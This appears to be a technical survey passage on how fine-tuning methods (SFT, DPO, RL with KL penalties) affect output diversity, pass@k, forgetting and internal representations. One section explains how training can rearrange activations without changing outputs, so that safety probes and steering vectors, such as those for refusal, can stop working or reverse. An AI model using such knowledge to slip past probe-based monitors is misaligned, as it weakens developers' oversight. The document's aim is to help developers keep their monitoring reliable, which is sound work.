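A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that it did not settle on 97. Across four prompts that asked for random numbers, the pretrained model was not consistently more varied than the fine-tuned ones. The post suggested that the KL penalty might have helped, since ordinary SFT usually has none.

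Commenters objected that the post measured only the spread of probabilities for the next token, which can stay wide while whole texts become alike. They cited an anecdote from the original post about an OpenAI model accidentally over-optimised for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt, although the wording on the way there could differ. A handful of prompts is too few to show which method narrows outputs more, but the dispute shows how easily people can blame RLHF for an effect that appears without it.

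### The loss at each stage

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT but not with the pretrained model, so their results do not include any loss of variety during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues could measure that loss because the developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, released a checkpoint after each stage of training. They tested 13 checkpoints of 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions, and collected 16 responses to each prompt.

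The Think models trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models. The Instruct models started from the Think SFT checkpoint and trained on examples from a broader range of sources. Both then went through DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

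| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety during SFT. Further SFT on the broader Instruct data then raised average variety from 38% to 62% of the pretrained level, so SFT does not always reduce variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, though the two stages are not directly comparable because the second started from a model that had already lost variety.

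Reinforcement learning in the Think and Instruct lines had no KL penalty, but it accounted for only 5 of the 66 points of variety that the Instruct models lost. Both lines had lost more than 60% of their variety before it began. A KL penalty at that stage would have kept the policy close to a model that already had little variety, and in the Think line it would have worked against a small recovery. The Instruct models lost 23 points during DPO, even though DPO's loss function is derived from the KL-penalised objective.

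Some tasks lost much more variety than the 15-task average. On school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning in the Instruct line removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety. The reward there favours correct answers, and the model came to rely more on its most common way of reaching them.

The RL-Zero models kept their variety, but this is limited evidence that RL-Zero training preserves it, because those models had not changed much. On the same mathematics problems, they answered 49% to 61% correctly on one attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model. Their stories beat the pretrained model's about half the time, whereas the Think and Instruct models' stories did so more than 97% of the time.

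Two measurement choices also matter. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although 1.0 was recommended for the pretrained model. They also removed the Think models' reasoning before comparing responses, so different routes to the same answer did not count as variety. When they made these models answer without reasoning, accuracy fell sharply on hard tasks but variety did not recover, which suggests that the narrowing is in the trained weights, not the response format.

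Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, applied PPO, DPO and two other preference methods to the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B. One of the methods, ORPO, uses no reference model. All four had similar combined scores for variety, so leaving out the reference model made no obvious difference. But the combined score averages wording, meaning and logical agreement, so opposite changes could cancel out, and the separate score for meaning did differ between methods. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training differ in how they affect the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs.

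### Variety among good answers

Some of the variety that models lose consists of mistakes, which are not worth keeping. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measured variety only among outputs that met a quality standard. They gave models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families 108 descriptions of input data and asked for any program that could process that data, sampling 32 programs for each description. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as duplicates if their results matched on every test input.

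Models trained with preference methods, including reinforcement learning, scored higher on this measure than SFT models, which in turn scored higher than pretrained models. But among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than SFT models. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, of which 9 are distinct, and a preference-trained model writes 28, of which 18 are distinct. The second model's valid programs are less varied (64% distinct compared with 90%), but it gives the user twice as many distinct ones.

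The size of the programming result should be treated with some caution because the pairwise formula, as printed, counts a valid program and a broken one as different. A set of 16 identical valid programs and 16 broken ones would score 52%, so the measure partly reflects how often programs fail. The formula for creative writing avoids this problem by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of each, and it gave the same ranking. Without the quality adjustment, the preference-trained models' stories were less varied than the SFT models'.

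Karouzos and colleagues found that the share of lost variety that came from removing mistakes depended on the task. When they counted only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained for instructions with checkable requirements, compared with 38% for short programming problems.

The KL penalty protects wrong answers as well as right ones, so greater variety under a stronger penalty could mean that the model has kept more of its mistakes.

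### Reverse KL and the fall in pass@k

Pass@k avoids that problem because wrong answers add nothing to it. *The Choice of Divergence* used it to test whether a reverse KL penalty preserves the solutions a model could already find. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on questions from the Bird dataset. They tested it on other Bird questions, a second query dataset called Spider, and six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO and DAPO ran without a KL penalty. All figures are percentages, and the mathematics column averages pass@k with k from 8 to 64.

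| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, reverse KL reduced the fall from 7.3 points under GRPO to 3.2. On Spider it made no difference compared with GRPO, and on mathematics it did worse than no penalty. The penalty therefore helped only on the kind of question the researchers applied it to.

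The paper also reports that models trained with GRPO, DAPO or reverse KL solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. Reverse KL retained more than the other two on Bird but only about as much as GRPO on Spider. Some of the missing 15% may be due to chance. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, and a model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a problem has only a 57% chance of solving it again in eight new attempts. The 85% figure would be more informative if compared with the share of problems that the original model solves again when sampled a second time.

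The reverse KL penalty was also weak. The researchers set its coefficient to 0.01 because the model learned less than it did with DAPO when the coefficient was above 0.02. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the exact optimum at 0.01 allows the probability of some responses to fall by a factor of e^100. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty weak enough not to slow learning may fail to protect pass@k, but it did not test a strong penalty.

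Pass@k does not always fall either. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics raised its average pass@k from 65.4% to 67.7% with GRPO and to 68.0% with reverse KL. The same kind of training lowered Llama's average from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO and to 49.6% with reverse KL.

### Rehearsing the model's own correct answers

The paper's alternative uses forward KL to train the model on what it already does well. Before training, the researchers sample eight responses to each question. If at least six are correct, they sample one more, and if that is also correct, they store it in an anchor dataset. For Llama, 2,248 of the 8,958 questions became anchors.

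On the remaining questions, the model trains on the reward alone, without any penalty. On an anchor question with stored response y, the loss is an estimate of the forward KL:

log ρ(y) − log π(y).

The first term is constant because the reference model is frozen, so training only has to raise log π(y). This is ordinary SFT on the model's own correct answers, and it doesn't need the reference model in memory. If the probability of a stored response falls from 20% to 1%, the loss rises by ln 20, or about 3 nats, even if the policy no longer produces that response during training.

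The Jensen–Shannon version in the table replaces forward KL with a symmetric measure, the average of each model's KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two.

On Bird, forward KL and reverse KL had almost the same pass@16. Forward KL's was 5 points higher on Spider and over 12 points higher on mathematics, although the anchor dataset contained neither kind of question. Rehearsing database queries was enough to keep mathematical performance at its original level.

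The new method changes more than the direction of the KL. It also leaves most questions unpenalised and rehearses only correct responses, and either change might explain the gain. Tests of α-divergences, a family that runs from reverse to forward KL, give better evidence about direction. As the measure moved towards forward KL, pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% to 82.5% and then 83.6%. However, the penalties may still differ in strength even when their coefficients are equal.

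In another test, the researchers built a model that wrote queries in five styles. After GRPO with reverse KL, the model used a single style for most of its responses, while forward KL preserved much more of the mix of styles.

A strong penalty can preserve nearly all of a model's pass@k. One variant of the Jensen–Shannon method applies both the reward and the rehearsal loss to every training question. Its pass@16 was 76.6% on Bird, slightly above the original model, and 90.3% on Spider, 3 points below the original. Its single-attempt accuracy on Bird was 57.4%, which is 1 point below GRPO and 5 points below the standard Jensen–Shannon run.

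The researchers advise against this setting, partly because storing the only correct response out of eight exaggerates how often the original model gave it. A developer who plans to sample many answers and check them might still accept the lower accuracy. Raising the standard version's penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.2 improved both pass@16 and single-attempt accuracy on Bird. Kirk and colleagues found the opposite in their sweep, so the effect of a stronger penalty depends on which penalty it is and where it applies.

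### Lost variety can spread to unsolved questions

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that a model can lose variety even on questions where the reward gives it no reason to change. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO and recorded every answer sampled during training, then drew the same number of answers from each starting model.

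At first, the model being trained solved new questions faster than the starting model did with repeated sampling, but it later slowed down and ended up solving fewer. It also produced fewer distinct answers than the starting model on questions it had not yet solved.

When every answer to a question is wrong, all the rewards in the GRPO group are equal and every advantage is zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the update for that question. The loss of variety on such questions must therefore come from updates on other questions, through the shared parameters. As the model becomes more certain about problems it can solve, it also produces fewer distinct answers to those it can't, which makes it less likely to produce a correct answer that the reward could reinforce.

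Some of the gap may arise because the trained model and the starting model left different questions unsolved. But the result is still evidence against the idea that covering a prompt is enough to protect it. The unsolved questions are training prompts, so the KL penalty in the baseline's objective covers them directly. The penalty is the only term that opposes drift on those questions, and it did not prevent the loss of variety. Song and colleagues note that their estimator of the penalty follows the gradient of forward KL, so choosing forward KL is not a complete remedy either.

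Their remedy rewards rare final answers. If the model has already given an answer N times to a question, the bonus is 1/√N, capped at 1. This helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve its test results, perhaps because it kept encouraging answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer seen once gains 0.5, while an answer seen 16 times loses 0.25.

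Another version penalises repeated answers within the current batch, which directly encourages variety at test time. Both methods beat ordinary GRPO on nearly all the reported pass@k measures, for k from 1 to 32. Counting answers is practical in mathematics, where the starting models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, but would be much harder for stories or advice.

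## Can outputs stay close while internal representations change?

A change in a model's internal representations may not show up in its outputs, whereas a loss of variety does if someone samples enough of them. A network can rearrange its activations without increasing the KL penalty if its later layers compensate. This matters to developers who use those activations to monitor or steer the model.

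### A rotation that leaves every output unchanged

Suppose a model's final representation of a request is two numbers. The model multiplies each number by an output weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of refusing. A developer has a linear probe, a classifier that detects a concept from a weighted sum of activations. This probe uses only the first number and flags a request as harmful if that number is positive.

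Now rotate every representation by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a), and rotate the output weights in the same way.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of a harmful request | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Representation of a harmless request | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Output weights | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Log-odds of refusing the harmful request | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds of refusing the harmless request | −3 | −3 |
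| Probe's reading of the harmful request | 2 | 1 |
| Probe's reading of the harmless request | −2 | 1 |

The model still refuses the harmful request 73% of the time and the harmless one 5% of the time. Rotating two vectors together never changes their dot product, so the outputs match on every prompt and the KL divergence is exactly zero. But the old probe now flags both requests, because the information that distinguishes them has moved to the second number, where a new probe could find it.

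Training has no particular reason to produce an exact rotation, but the penalty would do nothing to prevent one.

### Which changes count?

The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so two networks can do the same thing with their activations in a different order. Researchers therefore treat two representations as equivalent if a suitable transformation turns one into the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes six common types of transformation, including reordering neurons, rotation, uniform scaling and any invertible linear map.

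Raghu and colleagues argued that applying an invertible linear map should not count as a change in a representation, because the next linear layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such maps affect training, and that when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, this standard makes all full-rank representations equivalent.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) argues that the similarity of two representations depends on how flexible the probe reading them is. In the rotation example, a fixed probe can no longer recover the information, but the developer can recover it by retraining the probe.

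They also prove that two representations with the same information about the input are equally useful for every task that depends only on the input. But two models can do equally well on one task without representing the same information. For example, both might judge equally well whether a review is positive, although only one of them still represents the language of the review.

### Identical outputs and nearly identical outputs

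Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study what outputs reveal about the final representation. They consider models of the form

p(y|x) ∝ exp( f(x) · g(y) ),

where f(x) is the final representation of the input, or embedding, and g(y) is the output vector for a label or token. Language models have this form.

Building on earlier work, they show that if two such models give identical output distributions on all inputs, their embeddings are linearly equivalent:

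f(x) = A f′(x),

where f′ is the other model's embedding and A is a fixed invertible matrix. The rotation above is one such matrix. The result requires a diversity condition, which means that neither the embeddings nor the output vectors, measured from a chosen reference point, all lie in a smaller subspace. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so its output vectors can easily meet this condition.

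If training leaves the output vectors unchanged, A is the identity matrix, so models with identical outputs must also have identical final embeddings. Freezing the output weights therefore rules out the rotation in the example.

This guarantee does not hold when the outputs are only nearly identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models' outputs can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings are far from linearly equivalent.

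The proof constructs such a pair of models, which can be illustrated with five labels. In both models, the labels' output vectors have length ρ and are spaced at equal angles around a circle, and each input's embedding has length 1 and points toward its correct label. The order around the circle is A, B, C, D, E in one model and A, C, E, B, D in the other, with the embeddings moved to match their labels. Both models give the correct label the same probability, and their outputs differ only in which wrong labels are most likely.

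| ρ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 0.65 |
| 6 | 97% | 0.21 |
| 12 | 99.95% | 0.007 |
| 18 | 99.999% | 0.0002 |

The embeddings are the same in every row. If the labels are equally common, even the best linear map from one model's embeddings to the other's explains none of the variation in the second model's embeddings. In Nielsen and colleagues' own simulation, the KL fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18, but a linear similarity score never exceeded 0.001, where 1 means a perfect match.

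The difference barely affects KL because KL weights each log ratio by the label's probability. At ρ = 18, the two models' log-probabilities for each wrong label differ by about 20 nats, but those labels are so unlikely that they add almost nothing to the KL. Language models have the same gap between KL and log-probability differences, since only a few tokens are plausible at most points in a text. The gap may be wider in post-trained models that put nearly all their probability on one continuation.

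### A distance that does give a guarantee

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between two models that limits how different their representations can be. For each label, it scales the models' log-probabilities by how much they normally vary, then measures how much the difference between the models varies across inputs. It takes the largest result over the labels, and does the same with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged. Another term, with a very small weight, compares the scales.

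This distance does not weight labels by their probability, so a disagreement about an unlikely label counts as much as one about a likely label. In the simulation, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL fell to nearly zero.

If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.0001 for 4,096, a typical size for a language model. The theorem also requires the log-probabilities of all labels but one. The theorem identifies what a penalty would have to control, but its bound is too loose to give a practical guarantee for a large model.

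The researchers' evidence from real images is weaker than their theorem. They trained classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters in one run, and between the automobile and horse clusters in another. The two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a linear similarity of only 0.55.

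However, the KL divergence between these models was about 1.1 nats, which is not small. The experiment shows that equally good classifiers can organise their representations differently, but it does not show this for classifiers with nearly identical outputs. In tests on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which suggests that large models may differ less than the worst case allows.

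The theorem shows that models with close outputs can have dissimilar representations, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning produces such models. A fine-tuned model starts with the same representations as its reference and may never move far from them. The theorem also covers only the final embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues say that extending it to earlier layers, where developers often place probes, would first require new theory about those layers.

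### Measured drift after reinforcement learning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked changes in internal representations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers trained one autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, so each feature referred to the same direction throughout.

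They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps. The dictionary at layer 27 of 28 had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. The overlap between the original and current sets of active features (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) fell steadily from 1 to 0.716, which the researchers describe as a turnover of about 28%. If 0.716 is an average over prompts, about 27 of the 32 active features on a typical prompt stayed the same.

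They call the drift small, gradual and concentrated in late layers. The largest change in any feature's average activation was more than four times as large at layer 27 as at layer 6. About ten features accounted for much of the change. Those that grew stronger mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and mathematical markup. But the autoencoder left just over half the variance in the activations unexplained, so it could have missed other changes.

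This drift was visible in the outputs. The share of responses with the required answer format rose from 9% to 53% during training. Adding the strengthened features to the starting model's activations raised the share to 60% without any training. The internal change therefore seems to have caused the change in outputs that the reward encouraged.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports much larger drift in a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. At each of the model's 28 layers, Nabi averaged the activations for 200 mathematics problems and subtracted the average for 200 factual questions of similar length. This gives a direction that separates the two groups. Nabi then repeated this for a public version of the model that another developer had trained with GRPO on school mathematics.

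The cosine between the old and new directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular) averaged 0.453 across layers. Probes trained separately on each model gave a similar average of 0.445. The activations for individual prompts also changed. One minus the cosine between a prompt's old and new activations averaged 0.013 at the first layer and 0.511 at the final layer.

Even so, newly trained probes separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%. That is a weak test of whether subtle information survived, because a classifier using only the words in the prompts reached 99%. Nabi did not test the old probes on the new model.

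The size of the drift is also uncertain. The *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*, which describes the trained model, reports a modest gain on school mathematics, from 56% to 61%. Nabi ran the comparison model in a custom implementation and calls it a base model. If the trained model's developer started from a different version, the measured drift would include the difference between the two versions.

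Neither study shows how a KL penalty affects internal drift. Du and colleagues do not say whether their runs used one. Nabi lists the penalty among the public model's unknown settings, and the model card gives no coefficient.

### Evidence that holding outputs steady also steadies representations

Experiments with a known penalty are more encouraging. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it could recall before training fell from a peak of 93% to 78%.

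The proposed remedy, self-distillation, adds a forward KL penalty to the SFT loss. The reference model is a frozen copy made after one pass through the known facts. The penalty applies only to the training examples, but final accuracy on the held-out facts was still 91%. The model learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary SFT.

When the researchers used the original model as the reference instead, the fine-tuned model learned new facts more slowly and had lower held-out accuracy than with any other reference they tried. They suggest that the original model had not yet learned the question format, so the penalty also held back learning the format.

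Kaplan and colleagues taught the model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers. The researchers then measured how far the representations of real places that were not in the training data drifted at layer 14, the middle of the network. They defined drift as one minus the cosine between the old and new representations.

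| Training | Drift in held-out places |
|---|---|
| SFT, realistic names | About 11% |
| Self-distillation, realistic names | About 5% |
| SFT, random identifiers | About 5% |

In all three cases, drift reached about 5% in the first pass, while the model was learning the question format. It rose further only under ordinary SFT on realistic names. Self-distillation also preserved the relations between places better than SFT did. The cosine similarity between two held-out places changed by about 0.02 on average, compared with 0.07 under SFT.

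Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which a matrix links each subject's representation k to the output vector u of its answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η ( u_y · (u_new − ū) ) ( k_new · k_old ),

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly.

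The experiments fit this account. Before training, the realistic names had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with real cities, compared with 0.45 for random identifiers. After training on 10,000 new facts, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 10.3 points with realistic names and 2.1 points with random identifiers. After a million new facts, it had fallen by 39 points with realistic names and about 4 points with random identifiers.

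A penalty on how far the weights moved worked less well, leaving about 10 points of forgetting even with its strength chosen to match self-distillation's gradients. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the interference acts along the output directions, which KL constrains, while a general weight penalty is not specific to those directions.

They also tried applying the KL penalty to only the 76 tokens that the reference model ranked most likely at each position. This worked as well as the full penalty, reducing forgetting to about 3 points, while a penalty on 76 random tokens had no benefit. In Nielsen and colleagues' construction, KL misses a difference in representations at the unlikely labels, but in this experiment, ignoring unlikely tokens did not make the penalty less effective against forgetting.

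Elcock and colleagues found a similar link after training on mathematics and programming. They examined seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, using pairs of examples in which one showed the behaviour and the other did not. For each concept, they measured the distance between the two groups' average activations in the trained model and divided it by the same distance in the original model. A ratio below 1 means training has brought the groups closer together.

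SFT reduced this separation for several concepts, and a KL penalty partly restored it. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 with β = 0.05 and rose to 0.92 with a stronger penalty. GRPO also largely preserved the separation, but its penalty was probably too weak to be the main reason, as with the behavioural results.

Changes in separation also correlated with changes in behaviour. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 in absolute value, and the strongest was −0.95, for power-seeking. Elcock and colleagues suggest that some correlations are negative because the direction they extracted may represent the absence of a behaviour.

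But the ratio measures only the distance between the groups, not the direction from one to the other. In the rotation example, the distance is 4 before and after, so the ratio is 1 even though the old probe no longer works. Elcock and colleagues' results for GRPO can therefore be consistent with Nabi's.

Elcock and colleagues also found that during SFT without a penalty, some behaviours, such as sycophancy, got worse early in training and later partly recovered, while the distance from the original representations kept growing throughout. They suggest that early updates disturb many shared features and that later ones are more specific to the task. A developer who tested only the finished model's behaviour would have underestimated the internal change.

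### Reusing probes and steering vectors

Neither a low KL divergence on the training prompts nor a low cosine between the directions of the old and new probes is enough to tell whether a probe from the reference model still works. Suppose the activations in two groups follow normal distributions with equal spread in every direction, and the cosine between the probes' directions is 0.45. If the groups' averages are 3 standard deviations apart, the new probe has an AUROC of 98% and the old one 83%. If they are 10 standard deviations apart, both exceed 99.9%.

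Nabi's results show that different directions can both be accurate, even within one model. Near the middle of the original network, the directions found by the two methods had a cosine similarity of about 0.73, yet both separated the groups almost perfectly.

AUROC can also miss a practical failure, because it measures only how well a probe ranks examples, while a monitor needs a fixed threshold. Suppose harmless requests average 1.5 standard deviations below the threshold and harmful ones 1.5 above. The monitor flags about 7% of harmless requests. If training moves all the activations 1 standard deviation towards the harmful side, the ranking does not change, but the monitor flags 31% of harmless requests. The developer therefore needs to test the old probe on labelled examples from the new model, at the threshold the monitor will use.

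A steering vector, which developers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely, is riskier to reuse because it changes what the model does. In the rotation example, adding (1, 0) raises the log-odds of refusal by 1 before the rotation but lowers them by 1 afterwards. A vector meant to make the model more cautious would then make it less cautious, even though the original and rotated models give identical outputs when no vector is added.

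The right strength can also change. Du and colleagues found that adding the strengthened features worked best at a strength of 10, and that accuracy fell to almost zero at 20. If further training changes the scale of a model's activations, a strength that worked on the reference model may be too high or too low.

Developers can retrain a probe if they still have labelled examples. Otherwise, they can run the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the result. They need to test the map on prompts that weren't used to fit it, because with fewer prompts than dimensions, a linear map can usually match the activations perfectly even if they are unrelated. Kornblith and colleagues raised this problem, and it would arise with the 400 prompts and 1,024 dimensions in Nabi's study.

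Reusing a direction during training raises the same problem. Nabi discusses DiRL, a reinforcement learning method that takes a direction for reasoning from the starting model and keeps it fixed. The direction may still be useful, but Nabi recommends measuring whether it still matches the model's representations and suggests updating it if it does not. Developers could also penalise changes in activations directly, as LDIFS does, though its test in language models was inconclusive.

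### When does a hidden change matter?

If two models gave identical outputs on every prompt, a user who saw only those outputs couldn't tell them apart. An internal difference would then matter only to someone who read the activations, changed them or trained the model further.

Two models may agree on the prompts developers test, but for different internal reasons, and disagree on other prompts. Klabunde and colleagues note that when two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference. Comparing representations can therefore suggest where to look for changes in behaviour, but it also picks up harmless rearrangements.

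Two models that give the same outputs for every prompt can still respond differently to further training. Suppose we double every number in a model's final representation and halve its output weights. Its outputs do not change. But in ordinary gradient descent, the gradient for the output weights is proportional to the representation, so it doubles. The weight update is then multiplied by a representation that is also twice as large, so with the same learning rate, one step on the output weights changes the model's scores four times as much as before. A learning rate that was safe for the original model may be too high for the new one.

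Kaplan and colleagues' account of forgetting suggests that if training brings the representations of two subjects closer together without changing the model's answers about either, later learning about one is more likely to damage what the model knows about the other.

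## Does measuring the penalty on a wider set of prompts close the gap?

Many of the losses described so far occurred on prompts that the penalty did not cover. The direct fix is to compute the divergence on a second set of prompts from outside the new task (anchor prompts). In several experiments, this protected old behaviour better than a penalty on the training prompts and harmed the new task less. How much old behaviour it protects depends on which prompts the developer includes.

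### The objective with two sets of prompts

Write D for the prompts of the new task and A for the anchor prompts. The objective becomes

J(π) = average over D of ( expected reward − β KL(π || ρ) ) − λ × average over A of KL(ρ || π),

where λ sets the strength of the new term and β can be zero. The anchor term usually uses forward KL, because developers can then compute it on stored text instead of sampling new responses from the policy.

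If D and A do not overlap and the policy can produce any output distribution on each prompt, the two parts of the objective can be optimised separately. The optimum on D is the one derived earlier, and the optimum on A is the reference model. Raising β directly opposes the new behaviour, whereas raising λ does so only through the parameters shared by the two sets of prompts.

Anchor prompts can loosen the limit on average divergence that follows from the change-of-measure bound. In the earlier example, medical questions made up 0.1% of the training prompts, so the average divergence had to stay below 0.00002 nats to guarantee that medical accuracy changed by at most 10 points. If medical questions make up 10% of the anchor prompts, the same guarantee requires the average over A to stay below 0.002 nats, which is 100 times looser but still strict.

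Anchor prompts can come from stored data, general text or the reference model's own writing. Stored prompts from earlier tasks match those tasks best, but developers may have had to delete them. For this reason, Continual Policy Optimization penalises parameter changes instead. General text covers more subjects but has few examples of each.

### How replay differs from a penalty

Replay also uses old data, but it trains the model on old examples instead of comparing it with a reference model. If p is the distribution of stored responses to a prompt, the average replay loss is

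average of −log π(y) over p = H(p) + KL(p || π).

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. Replay therefore pulls the policy towards the data, while the penalty pulls it towards the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer 70% of the time and every stored example contains the correct answer. Replay pushes the policy's probability of giving the correct answer towards 100%, while the penalty pulls it towards 70%.

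The two methods have the same average effect if the stored responses are unfiltered samples from the reference model. The forward-KL anchor dataset described earlier falls in between, because it keeps only the model's correct answers. Interleaving safe examples with harmful ones works like replay, since it trains on the examples' own wording.

### An early test with images

In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) added new tasks to image classifiers without using the old training data. They gave the network a separate output layer for each task. Before training on a new task, they recorded the old layer's predictions for the new images. They then trained the network on the new labels, with a second loss term that kept the old layer's predictions close to the recorded ones.

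This penalty did not directly oppose the new labels, because they applied to a different output layer, whereas a language model has only one output layer for all its tasks. All the images came from the new task, and Li and Hoiem acknowledged that these images might represent the old task poorly. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, the original task of recognising objects in photographs, on which the network started at about 57%.

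| New task | Fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Training on old and new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 55.3% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| Indoor scenes | 53.9% | 55.9% | 56.4% |
| Bird species | 50.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 47.0% | 49.8% | 57.0% |

The penalty prevented more than 60% of the loss after training on birds, but less than 30% after training on digits. Also training on the original photographs and their labels prevented almost all of the loss, but that is replay rather than a wider penalty. The digits result shows that a penalty may protect little when its inputs look nothing like those of the old task.

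Another team had independently developed a nearly identical method, A-LTM, and concluded that the old data was necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They started with a large dataset and added small ones, while the other team did the reverse.

### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

OpenAI tested whether a stronger penalty could make up for missing prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used the pretraining term described earlier to reverse losses on benchmarks that differed from OpenAI's API prompts. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this term as keeping the model close to a dataset.

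The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter model when the prompt included a few worked examples. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
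| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining text reversed most of the losses. The recovery was less complete without worked examples, and the SQuAD score in that setting remained more than 4 points below GPT-3's.

Ouyang and colleagues then removed the pretraining term from the 1.3-billion-parameter model and instead raised the KL coefficient to as high as 2.0, 100 times the default. The reference in these runs was the pretrained GPT-3 model, which still had the lost skills. Performance on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, even though the reward fell sharply. Results were similar when the reference was the model from which reinforcement learning began.

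The two remedies use different text and also have different targets, since one pulls the model towards data and the other towards another model. But the targets should be close, because GPT-3 had learned to predict the same kind of text. The more likely explanation is that a penalty on API prompts, however strong, does not constrain reading comprehension closely enough. A run with a KL penalty on pretraining text would have separated the effect of the text from the effect of the target.

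The amount of pretraining text OpenAI chose to mix in also doubled the training time. When the researchers trained the small model for twice as many episodes, its scores on both reading benchmarks fell slightly below GPT-3's despite the mixing.

### A small penalty on ordinary conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied a KL penalty on general chat data while training models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would have changed their response. The correct answers came from experiments on the original model, so they would become outdated if training changed the model's behaviour.

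In a preliminary experiment with one model, Qwen3-8B, the researchers added a KL penalty towards the original model on 1% of the training samples. They computed the penalty over the full vocabulary on conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. The ordinary training loss applied only to the yes-or-no predictions.

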